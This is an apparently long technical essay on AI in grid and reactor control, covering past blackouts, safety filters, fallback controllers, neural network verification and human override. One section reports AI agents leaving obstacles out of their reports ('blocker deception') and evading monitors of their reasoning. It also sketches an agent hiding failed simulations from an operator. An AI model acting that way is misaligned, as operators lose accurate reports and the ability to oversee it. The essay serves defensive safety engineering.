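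NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributed the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". By the same reasoning, a utility that blames a bad AI forecast on model drift still has to explain why nobody was checking for drift.

A grid that relies on AI has more programs that can stop working unnoticed. An AI adviser that has crashed may look the same as one with nothing to recommend. FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that its alarm system had failed. A small separate program could provide one by checking for a test message every minute and raising an alarm if none arrives. A backup AI also needs to start from a clean state, or the fault that stopped the first may stop it as well. AI might have helped in 2003 because valid readings were still arriving, and a detector that used them could have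 identified the lines that were out of service.

### Agents that leave out problems

An AI agent could similarly mislead a control room by leaving a problem out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

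The models otherwise did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds these results less reassuring than they seem because newer models are also better at recognising tests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, so a second program that reads this reasoning may miss some omissions. None of these results shows how often an agent would omit a problem in a control room.

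Suppose an operator asks an agent whether a line can go out of service for maintenance. The agent sets up 1,000 simulations, each of a different failure, but 40 do not run because a neighbouring utility's data file is missing. It reports that it found no overloads, which is true of the 960 that ran, and the operator approves the work. If one of the other 40 failures would overload a line, the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule and nobody in the control room knows. After 15:05 on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's grid also failed to meet the rule without its operators knowing.

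A colleague can check an invented line rating against the manual, but has nothing to check when the agent leaves something out. One remedy is to have the simulator display how many simulations finished, so that operators do not depend on the agent for that number.

### April 2025: half a minute to respond

AI did not cause the Iberian blackout either. ENTSO-E traced it to a combination of factors, mostly involving voltage. Alternating-current equipment exchanges reactive power, which affects voltage but delivers no net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so grid operators need enough of this equipment in the right places.

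According to the Government of Spain (2025), the trouble began on the evening of 27 April. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten power stations to help control voltage the next day. One became unavailable at 20:00, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement for the middle of the day. Voltages were unstable from 09:00 on 28 April, though within legal limits. An unusual oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid, began at 12:03, and another began at 12:19. Operators damped both, but the measures they used raised the voltage. They called on another power station in the south, which needed an hour and a half to start.

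| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The system has collapsed |

Each loss of generation raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60 per cent of its supply, in five seconds, according to Naharnet's *Spain says April's blackout caused by multiple technical factors, not cyberattack*. Digital Substation reports that coordination calculations had shown the grid was N-1 secure that morning. Portugal's transmission system was back by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

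Only 33 seconds passed between the first loss in the table and the collapse. Red Eléctrica had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic equipment cut off customers, as it should when supply falls short, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up, so cutting demand can raise it further.

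An AI adviser that waited for a person's approval would have been useless during those 33 seconds. It could have helped earlier, for instance by warning the previous evening that the schedule left too little voltage control. Only automatic equipment could act in the last half-minute, but that is not necessarily a reason to use AI. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* states that the technology already exists for its recommended fixes, which include better voltage control by generators and better settings for disconnecting them. An AI emergency controller trained only on supply shortages might also have cut off customers.

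### Many controllers, one signal

Many of the generators that disconnected in Spain were responding to high voltage. Some disconnected within the permitted limits, but the government found that others did so improperly. Data from one inverter company also showed that small units, such as household solar panels, disconnected. Disconnecting can protect a solar farm, but if many disconnect at once, they can bring down the grid.

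Some solar and wind farms also absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If the proportion is 0.2, farms that together cut their output by 1,000 megawatts absorb 200 fewer megavars (the unit of reactive power). The voltage rises, even though every farm has followed its settings.

AI could make such coincidences more common, because controllers that learn from the same prices may learn to act at the same moment. Suppose 400 megawatts of batteries are selling power when the price drops at 21:00. If all their controllers switch to charging, the grid loses 400 megawatts of supply and gains 400 megawatts of demand, a swing of 800 megawatts within seconds. This could happen even if every battery used a different company's software and every decision made sense for the battery's owner. If the controllers spread the change over ten minutes, the swing would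 be 80 megawatts a minute, which generators could match more easily.

### Telling a fault from an attack

The Spanish government took more than two weeks after the Iberian blackout to rule out a cyberattack on the grid operator, according to Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025). The full official inquiry took 49 days. More than 75 people in six teams examined the grid operator, control centres and power plants, and found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. Some data was incomplete or contradictory, and some never arrived. The teams also found security weaknesses, which could have led a less thorough inquiry to blame a cyberattack by mistake.

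The 2003 failure would have looked suspicious because chart pens that keep drawing the last valid reading resemble the false displays that Stuxnet produced. But the task force's interim report found no evidence of sabotage by insiders or outsiders, according to IT World Canada.

A faulty AI model can be harder to investigate than a stalled program. Drift and deliberate poisoning can both leave a model that runs normally but gives bad answers, with no malicious program to find. The detectors meant to show which occurred can also drift, as most of those Shi and colleagues tested did. Investigators therefore need the original training data and a dated copy of each version of the model to see when its answers changed.

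In the first minutes, operators can stop relying on the suspect software and check readings that do not pass through it, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. They should also save the logs before restarting anything, because a restart that clears an ordinary fault may erase evidence of an intruder.

### AI faults in 2025 and 2026

There is not yet enough public evidence to count AI faults in energy operations reliably. The Iberian blackout, the best documented of these two years, had causes other than AI. Utilities described more mundane problems to Wilden in 2026, including uneven results and outputs they could not audit.

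Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expected early adopters to bear the cost of poor implementations. Without specific rules, a utility that traces a bad decision to its forecasting model may have no duty to report it. Many errors would also never look like incidents. If a demand forecast is 300 megawatts too low and reserve generators cover the gap, the only visible effect may be a higher bill.

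Even a willing utility may not know that a vendor's product contains AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that it can be hard to produce a good audit trail of a model's decisions. An investigator may therefore record that an operator opened the wrong breaker without learning that an AI assistant had recommended it.

A short public list of faults involving AI would be weak evidence that such faults are rare. Suppose AI contributes to 20 faults a year, investigators recognise its role in one in ten, and half of those cases become public. Each fault then has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on the list, and the chance that none appears in a given year is 36 per cent. The count could also be low because AI has had little authority so far, since a person still makes the decision in most of the uses that operators have adopted. To judge the risk, researchers would need to know how often AI systems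 failed and how many hours they ran at each delegation level. Utilities could start by recording, after every disturbance, which models were running and what they had recommended, even when nobody suspects that AI contributed.

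## Engineering limits on what the AI can do

Engineers can limit the damage from an AI failure without predicting how the AI will fail. They can restrict which equipment it can reach, which commands that equipment accepts and how large a change each command can make. These restrictions work whether the cause is drift, a badly chosen reward or an intruder, as long as the same fault or intruder cannot remove them.

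### Protection the AI cannot alter

A relay or a reactor trip limits the harm from a bad AI decision only if it is independent of the AI. It needs its own sensors, its own connection to the breaker or control rods, and settings that the AI cannot change. The Saudi plant attacked in 2017 had a separate safety system, but the intruders could reach and reprogram it. Utilities can also weaken the separation, for instance by letting a wildfire model change protection settings. A safer design would let the model choose only between two settings that engineers have tested, neither of which turns the protection off.

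Protection also has to be simple enough to test thoroughly. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, describes a problem from the 1990s, when nuclear plants began replacing analogue safety circuits with software. The programs were too long to verify with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software does what it should. Some engineers put the practical limit for these methods at about 20,000 lines of code. For certain very high-impact systems, engineers instead wrapped the complicated device in a simple logic device that they could test completely.

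The same approach suits AI. A logic device with 12 yes-or-no inputs and no memory has 4,096 possible combinations of inputs, so engineers can test them all. A neural network that reads 12 measurements, each stored as a 16-bit number, has more than 10⁵⁷ possible combinations, which is far too many to test.

Protective relays act only when a line reaches its trip point, however, so an AI that kept pushing lines to that point could cause a blackout even if every relay worked correctly. Fixed relay settings also go out of date. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) warns that renewable energy has produced new grid behaviour that challenges existing settings and could lead to cascading failures. Engineers therefore also need limits that act before the relays do.

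### One-way data flow

A data diode sends readings out of a plant through hardware that has no return path, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over an AI outside the plant can read the data and give bad advice, but cannot send a command back through the diode. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but it relies on settings that an intruder or a careless employee might change.

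CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks, with a staging area where staff can audit what leaves. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so the receiving software has to check for missing messages, for example by looking for breaks in their numbering.

One-way data flow suits forecasting, maintenance and other work at levels 1 and 2. Bad advice can still reach the plant through a person who acts on it, and a tampered model can still arrive in an update that staff carry in. An AI at level 3 needs some way to send commands. In the PUR-1 experiment, the AI sent its commands to a separate rig that moved one weak rod, while a diode remained on the reactor's own control system.

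### Restricted commands and rates of change

The controller that receives an AI's commands can reject any that are not on a short approved list. It can also limit the size and speed of each change and the total change over a period. A limit on size alone achieves little, because an AI restricted to 1 megawatt per command could still add 60 megawatts in a minute by sending a command every second.

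Limiting how fast the AI can change output gives operators time to respond. In the earlier example, 50 battery sites share one AI model and together supply 2,000 megawatts. If each site's controller lets the AI change output by at most 4 megawatts a minute, a flaw in the model could cut supply by up to 200 megawatts a minute, and losing the whole supply would take at least ten minutes. Operators could use that time to start other generators and disconnect the AI.

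Limiting how quickly batteries respond removes part of their value. Engineers can avoid this by letting a fixed rule in each battery react at full speed to a fall in frequency, and applying the slower limit only to the AI's commands.

These limits belong in the controller that moves the equipment, because an intruder who takes over the AI's software could delete any limits written into it. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to limit AI's active control when no person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice. Where an AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention.

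### Safety filters

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions, so it blocks many actions that would be harmless in better ones. A safety filter instead calculates what the grid can take at that moment. It chooses the action u that is closest to the AI's request, u_AI, and keeps every limit:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖²

subject to F_l + a_l u ≤ F_l,max for every line l

Here F_l is the measured flow on line l, F_l,max is its limit, and a_l is the flow that each megawatt of action adds. A fuller version would include voltages, reverse flows and the flows after each failure under the N-1 rule. If the request stays within every limit, the filter passes it unchanged.

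Suppose a line carries 92 megawatts against a limit of 100, and each megawatt that the AI shifts from one generator to another adds 0.6 megawatts to the line. If the AI requests a shift of 15 megawatts, carrying it out would bring the flow to 101. The filter solves 92 + 0.6u = 100, where u is the size of the shift, and allows 13.3 megawatts.

| Case | Flow the filter reads (MW) | Shift requested (MW) | Shift allowed (MW) | True flow afterwards (MW) |
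|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 92 | 15 | 13.3 | 100 |
| False reading | 84 | 15 | 15 | 101 |
| False reading, larger request | 84 | 30 | 26.7 | 108 |
| Correct reading, 3 MW safety margin | 92 | 15 | 8.3 | 97 |
| Correct reading, 8 MW safety margin | 92 | 15 | 0 | 92 |
| Correct reading, but each MW really adds 0.8 | 92 | 15 | 13.3 | 102.7 |

The filter needs accurate sensor readings. If false data injection or a faulty meter makes the flow look 8 megawatts too low, the filter can permit an overload of up to 8 megawatts. A safety margin of 8 megawatts would prevent that, but on this line it would also block the AI completely when the reading was correct. Feeding the filter from a protected meter that neither the AI nor its vendor can alter avoids most of that restriction. The last row shows that the filter also needs an accurate grid model, since the effect of each megawatt changes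 when another line goes out of service.

Sometimes no available action satisfies every limit. If a failure elsewhere pushes the line to 103 megawatts, the filter has to replace the AI's request with a shift of at least 5 megawatts in the opposite direction, which the generators may be unable to provide. For such cases, designers can let the filter exceed a limit slightly at a high mathematical penalty, or have it hand control to another system.

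Some researchers put the correction inside the model. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes neural networks with "repair" layers that turn a proposed dispatch into one that satisfies the constraints. This makes the model's normal answers more useful, but an attacker who replaces the model also replaces its repair layer, so protection against tampering still requires a separate filter.

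A filter could also check conventional software. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, a filter that would change the commands from automatic generation control when a transmission line was about to exceed its limit. Most published filters for power grids have run only in simulation.

### Control barrier functions

Line flows respond almost at once to a change in generation, but frequency can keep falling for several seconds after a controller acts. A filter that acted only when frequency reached its limit would therefore be too late. Control barrier functions therefore restrict how fast the system may approach a limit.

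An engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If frequency must stay above 59.5 hertz, h can be the frequency minus 59.5. With α at 0.5 per second, frequency may fall by up to 0.25 hertz a second when it is at 60 hertz, by 0.05 at 59.6 and not at all at 59.5. A system that starts in the safe range and always meets the condition stays there. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such conditions with performance goals in a calculation that a controller can solve in real time. They had cars in mind.

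On a grid, the ideal filter needs information from the whole network, which takes time to collect. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents an approximation that runs separately in each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese tested it in a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid. They also calculated how far frequency could stray beyond its limits because of measurement errors, changing demand and the filter's delay. The filter cannot get more power from an inverter that is already at full output.

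The rate of change of frequency is harder to measure than frequency itself, because small errors grow when software subtracts one reading from the next. If two readings a tenth of a second apart are each wrong by 0.005 hertz in opposite directions, the calculated rate is wrong by 0.1 hertz a second, twice the rate of fall allowed at 59.6 hertz in the example. Smoothing the readings reduces the error but delays the filter.

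The filter must monitor voltage as well as frequency, because one that monitored only frequency would have missed the start of the 2025 Iberian blackout. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) built a filter that covers both and can be added to an existing controller. They then calculated outer bounds on every state the filtered system could reach, given specified forecast uncertainty, to show that the system would stay within its limits. They demonstrated this on a small two-area grid and a 39-node grid.

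Albustami and colleagues note that engineers today mostly simulate a handful of failures and check the results, which leaves all other conditions untested. But the researchers' own proof applies only while the equipment behaves smoothly between switching events. It does not cover the moments when a relay disconnects a line or a generator reaches a hard limit, which matter most in a spreading blackout.

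### Fallback controllers

The Simplex design, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, can remove the AI from control, whereas a filter only corrects its individual actions. The design has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the system approaches a dangerous state. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the monitor, so the complex one can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

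The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a faulty AI could raise the flow on a line by 5 megawatts a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the simple controller needs another minute to take effect. The flow could rise by 10 megawatts before it stopped, so a line with a limit of 100 megawatts needs a switching threshold of 90. The line in the filter example, at 92 megawatts, would already be under the simple controller. Checking every six seconds would allow a threshold of 94.5 megawatts.

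Conventional controllers already exist for many of the jobs that operators might give to AI. At a reactor, PID control could take over from a learned controller, with the protection system as a backup. Switching back is harder on a grid because, if a learned dispatch model fails its checks, the conventional software may need several minutes to calculate a new dispatch. Operators would meanwhile have to keep the last good dispatch, even though demand may have changed.

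CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to set thresholds, for poor performance as well as danger, for returning to non-AI systems. One threshold can be based on how often a filter corrects the AI's requests. If the filter normally corrects one request in a thousand and suddenly corrects half of them, the AI or its data has probably gone wrong, even though the system is still within its limits. A person can also order the switch to non-AI systems, but the design should not depend on somebody noticing the problem in time. The agencies also want incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

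FirstEnergy's backup alarm server inherited the main server's fault in 2003, and a fallback for an AI must not inherit the AI's faults. A fallback that uses the same false measurements will also make bad decisions, although they will be more predictable. The fallback also needs regular use. If the AI runs 99.9 per cent of the time, the fallback runs for less than nine hours a year, and a fault in it could go unnoticed until an emergency.

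An attacker may trigger the fallback, for example by sending readings that make the AI look unreliable. Owners should therefore ensure the grid can run acceptably on the fallback for days, at a higher cost if necessary. They should also require a deliberate decision to restore the AI, so that control does not switch back and forth.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a neural network's output will stay within certain bounds for every input in a stated range, whereas testing can only sample that range.

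Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced this approach to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They studied networks that label the state of a grid "safe" or "unsafe", mainly according to whether it meets the N-1 rule. Each artificial neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, so they could describe it with an on-off variable. Optimisation software then searched for the smallest change to a given state that would alter the label. Any smaller change provably leaves the label the same. An operator might learn, for instance, that the network labels the grid safe whenever one generator produces 50 to 100 megawatts and another produces 30 to 80.

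Such a proof shows what the network will answer, but that answer can still be wrong. On a 9-node grid, the network labelled 98.3 per cent of test cases correctly. The number of on-off variables also grows with the number of neurons, which slows the search. Removing 80 per cent of the connections between neurons cut the average search time from 5.5 seconds to 0.3 seconds, but lowered accuracy to 97.8 per cent.

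In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the worst overload that could result from a model trained to set generator dispatch rather than assign labels. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times the figure from conventional testing. It occurred at the edges of the range of demand used in training, so training on a wider range than the model will face in service reduces the problem. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) examined a different question on larger grids: how much more a learned dispatch could cost than the best one. The software had a time limit of six hours for each problem.

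Newer tools are faster because they calculate bounds instead of searching for the exact worst case. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the software computes guaranteed bounds on the output and, if these are too loose, divides the input range and tries again. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, each part of the sum max(0, x) + max(0, −x) can reach 1, so a crude bound on the sum is 2. If the software treats negative and positive x separately, one part is always zero and the bound falls to 1, the true maximum.

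In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used this tool to check every operating limit in the full alternating-current equations, for any combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values. They also penalised the worst case during training. The table shows how far voltage might exceed its limits, as a fraction of the grid's normal voltage.

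| Grid | Worst violation in 5,000 tests, new training | Guaranteed ceiling, ordinary training | Guaranteed ceiling, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 nodes | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 nodes | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 nodes | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. The permitted voltage range is typically only about 0.95 to 1.05, so a ceiling of 0.35 beyond the limit is validly proven but too high to be useful yet. On the 57-node grid, the new training did eliminate line overloads across the whole range. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can cut a generator's setting back to its limit, whereas voltages and line flows are not set directly. Proofs are therefore most valuable for voltages and line flows.

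The proof covers one version of the model on one grid layout. A retrained model or a grid with a line out of service needs a new proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by verifying graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout as an input. Its power-system test, which the paper calls a feasibility demonstration, covers only small changes to power at each node.

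A search for bad cases can be useful even without a proof. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. It searches for the conditions in which those decisions would cut off the most customers, even after operators had adjusted the generators as well as possible. With the largest network on a 118-node grid, the search found a loss about 40 per cent greater than the worst of 100 random samples. This proves that the loss can be at least that large, but does not rule out a larger one.

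| Work | What it establishes | Inputs covered | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | The "safe" or "unsafe" label does not change | A region around a chosen state | 162 nodes |
| Venzke and colleagues | Worst overload and extra cost | A stated range of demand | 300 nodes |
| *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* | Ceiling on extra cost, simplified equations | A range around reference demand | 1,354 nodes |
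| Giraud and colleagues | Ceiling on violations of every operating limit | Loads at 60 to 100% of nominal | 793 nodes |
| Chevalier and colleagues | A loss of supply that can occur | Loads within 25% of normal | 118 nodes |
| Tumlin and colleagues | Predicted voltage stays within limits | Small changes around 10 states | 24 nodes |

Real transmission grids have thousands of nodes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The tool that Giraud and colleagues used came first in that contest. The organisers had to tighten their rules because computers round numbers, so a case very close to a limit can pass on one machine and fail on another. A margin can absorb such differences, but a proof about the model does not correct a false reading.

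### Bright lines and their cost

Some engineers want firm rules about which kinds of AI may act alone. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* proposes "bright-line" criteria based on how critical the controlled system is and whether the AI is generative, like a language model, or a machine-learning system with testable behaviour. The criteria came from a working group of control-system suppliers, whose participants included staff from Honeywell, Hitachi, Schneider Electric and NERC. The International Society of Automation hosted the work but has not adopted it as an official position.

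| Criticality | Examples | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safety-related reactor systems, high-impact grid control | Advises a person, who decides | May act alone |
| Middle | Reactor systems "important to safety", medium-impact grid control | Advises a person, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | The rest of a nuclear plant, low-impact grid control | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

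The briefing puts its cutoff between the highest and middle levels, but its table requires a human decision at both. In practice, generative AI gains some freedom only at the lowest level.

The rule for generative AI is sensible and easy to check, but the permission for machine learning is too broad. The working group reasons that engineers can test machine learning because it can be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer to the same inputs. But a deterministic model can be consistently wrong, and the models that Giraud and colleagues verified are deterministic and still have large possible violations. A model that keeps learning in service also changes after engineers have tested it.

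In one of the briefing's fictional cases, a machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric-car charging station can draw. An operator follows an AI assistant's advice to set the limit accordingly, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The rule for generative AI would not have prevented this, because a person made the decision. The suggested remedy is to check such settings against live grid data, which is close to a safety filter. A better criterion would be how much harm the AI's worst permitted command could do, and whether an independent limit would stop it.

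The main objection to strict limits is that they would remove much of the benefit of using AI. Giraud and colleagues report that their fastest model solved the 793-node problem about 60,000 times faster than conventional software. If the conventional calculation takes a minute, the model needs about a thousandth of a second. A two-minute human review would then make the process slower than the conventional calculation alone. PNNL argues that moving machine learning to local control makes instant decisions feasible, but a rule requiring human approval would prevent them. Operators may also eventually abandon such a rule. In another of the briefing's fictional accounts, they gradually give an AI control of breakers because it has proved faster and less prone to error than they are.

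This is a strong objection to requiring human approval of every action, but a weaker one to automatic limits. In the filter example, reducing the shift from 15 megawatts to 13.3 costs about 50 dollars an hour if the cheaper generator saves 30 dollars per megawatt-hour. The filter costs nothing when the request is already safe, and it works at machine speed. There is also good reason to keep the limits for now, because PNNL found that one algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid was only 85 per cent reliable in its decisions.

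Owners can recover some of the lost benefit by measuring conditions better, without trusting the AI more. Engineers often set a line's limit for hot, still weather, when the wire cools slowly. If sensors show that a cold wind lets the line in the example carry 115 megawatts safely, the filter can allow the full 15-megawatt shift. The owner would then have to protect the weather sensors as carefully as the flow meter, because a false temperature reading could raise the limit on a line that is already too hot.

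## Human override: authority, time and skill

Automatic limits still leave some decisions to people. A safety filter may find no action that satisfies every limit, or a fallback controller may keep the grid running but with drawbacks that somebody has to weigh. Human override is a person's authority and practical ability to stop, reverse or replace an AI's action. A stop button provides only part of this, because the person needs six things at the same time.

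| Condition | On the grid | At a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Certified operators may order switching and cut off customers | Licensed operators may trip the reactor |
| A signal that something is wrong | Readings and alarms that do not pass through the AI | Separate instruments for power, pressure and temperature |
| Enough time | From a fraction of a second to hours | Automatic protection covers the first seconds, and later decisions allow minutes or hours |
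| A control path separate from the AI | Manual SCADA commands, telephone calls, crews at substations | A hard-wired trip, and pumps and valves that staff can work locally |
| A safe state | None for the whole grid, only safer arrangements | Shut down, with cooling |
| Practised skill | Simulator training and restoration drills | Simulator training and regular tests |

If each of the six conditions held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once only 74 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, because one network fault can both freeze the readings and block manual commands.

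### What happens after someone presses stop

Suppose the 50 battery sites that share an AI model are supplying 2,000 megawatts when an operator switches the model off. If the batteries stop supplying power, the operator has caused a loss larger than the grid's 1,800 megawatts of reserve can cover. If they hold their last output instead, and have 4,000 megawatt-hours stored, the operator has two hours to start other generators. Designers have to choose between these responses in advance, and operators have to know which one to expect.

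Operators cannot safely switch off the whole grid, because doing so would cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the cooling equipment at nuclear plants.

A reactor does have an off state, but it needs looking after. A common textbook approximation for the heat that remains is:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of running, the decay heat is about 1.1 per cent of full power an hour after shutdown and 0.5 per cent after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1.1 per cent is 33 megawatts, enough to boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. To remove this heat, an operator who trips the reactor because the AI seems untrustworthy still needs pumps, valves and readings that do not depend on the AI.

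Automation can also get in the operator's way. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) draws on work at the Halden research centre in Norway to list ways automation can fail, including automatic systems that block critical operator actions, hide a failed component or work against each other. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the flight software worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data.

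A safety filter could cause the same problem. If a false reading makes the filter reject the right command, an operator whose commands pass through it can't get that command through. Operators should therefore be able to bypass the filter, but not the relays behind it.

### Approval, interruption and review

People can approve an AI's action beforehand (level 2 on the NRC's scale), watch and interrupt it (level 3), or only review it afterwards (level 4). Which of these is possible often depends on events on the grid.

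| Grid event | Time available | Approve first? | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | No | No |
| Voltage collapse, as in Spain in 2025 | About half a minute | No | No |
| Routine adjustment of generators | Seconds between signals | No | Yes, by switching to manual control |
| Faulty AI cutting battery output, with a rate limit | About 10 minutes | Not at level 3 | Yes, if someone notices early |
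| Return to the N-1 rule after a failure | Up to 30 minutes | Usually | Yes |
| Next day's generation schedule | Hours | Yes | Yes |

Interruption works only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < T

where T is the time before harm occurs. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. An operator who needs one minute to notice, five to understand the cause, two to decide and four to get the switching done finishes with three minutes to spare. If a second problem doubles the time needed to understand the first, the operator is two minutes late.

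Operators also need enough time to check each action before approving it. If an AI proposes an action every 30 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can check only a quarter of the proposals. The rest go through unread, even if the log records them as approved.

Reviewing decisions afterwards can catch an error that an AI keeps repeating, though it cannot undo a blackout. If 5 per cent of an AI's small daily decisions are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision. Sampling 20 a day for three days raises that chance to 95 per cent.

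TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses an AI tool whose plans need an operator's approval. The tool, GridOptions, checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans to relieve them, with evidence for and against each. The operator chooses a plan and arranges the switching. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision aids used in a grid control room, and classes it as leaving full control with people.

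Operators have less time but better information as an event approaches. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. It proposes using AI differently at each stage. A day ahead, the operator would compare plans for different weather forecasts without committing to one. During the day, the operator and the AI would refine a set of plans for use as conditions change. When a line fails unexpectedly, the operator would tell the AI which region to study and limit the calculation to under five minutes. TenneT's existing tool does not yet take such directions.

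Reactor operators do not always have less work when they can interrupt automation than when they must approve its actions. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two simulator studies for the NRC in which participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed emergency procedures. In one arrangement the automation waited for consent, and in the other it went ahead unless the operator objected. Letting it go ahead sped up some responses, but in some scenarios participants felt more rushed and reported more work, particularly on simpler tasks. When the automation does not wait for consent, the operator has to keep up with it to object in time. The automation in these studies followed written procedures, so a learned system with less predictable actions could be even harder to supervise.

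### How supervising a machine changes people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with those they do not know how to automate. Operators then get less practice, although they are expected to take over in the worst conditions. Even a motivated person can watch closely for a rare event for only about half an hour. And if a computer has the job because it decides faster or weighs more information, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, which seldom needs help, may require the most spending on training.

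Her argument rested on reasoning and earlier research, not on a new experiment. Later experiments have tested one part of it, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

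Other research suggests that experts are less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in what they were judging. All four of the others used experts on tasks from their own work, and three more studies with such experts found only weak effects. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise is not a dependable safeguard, particularly after a run of correct answers, and a good grid AI would produce very long runs.

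Evidence from reactor control rooms suggests that working habits affect whether operators catch automation errors. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators*, reports tests of a computerised procedure system that shows a green tick when the plant meets a step's condition and a red cross when it does not. Researchers made the system show wrong marks. Unlicensed operators at a training centre spotted the false crosses but missed the false ticks, probably because a cross holds up the work while a tick lets it continue. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew did not make this mistake. Their plant's written rules told them to check everything, and they had trained to do so. Bye asks how this checking affects workload. A crew that checks every step gives up some of the time that automation saves.

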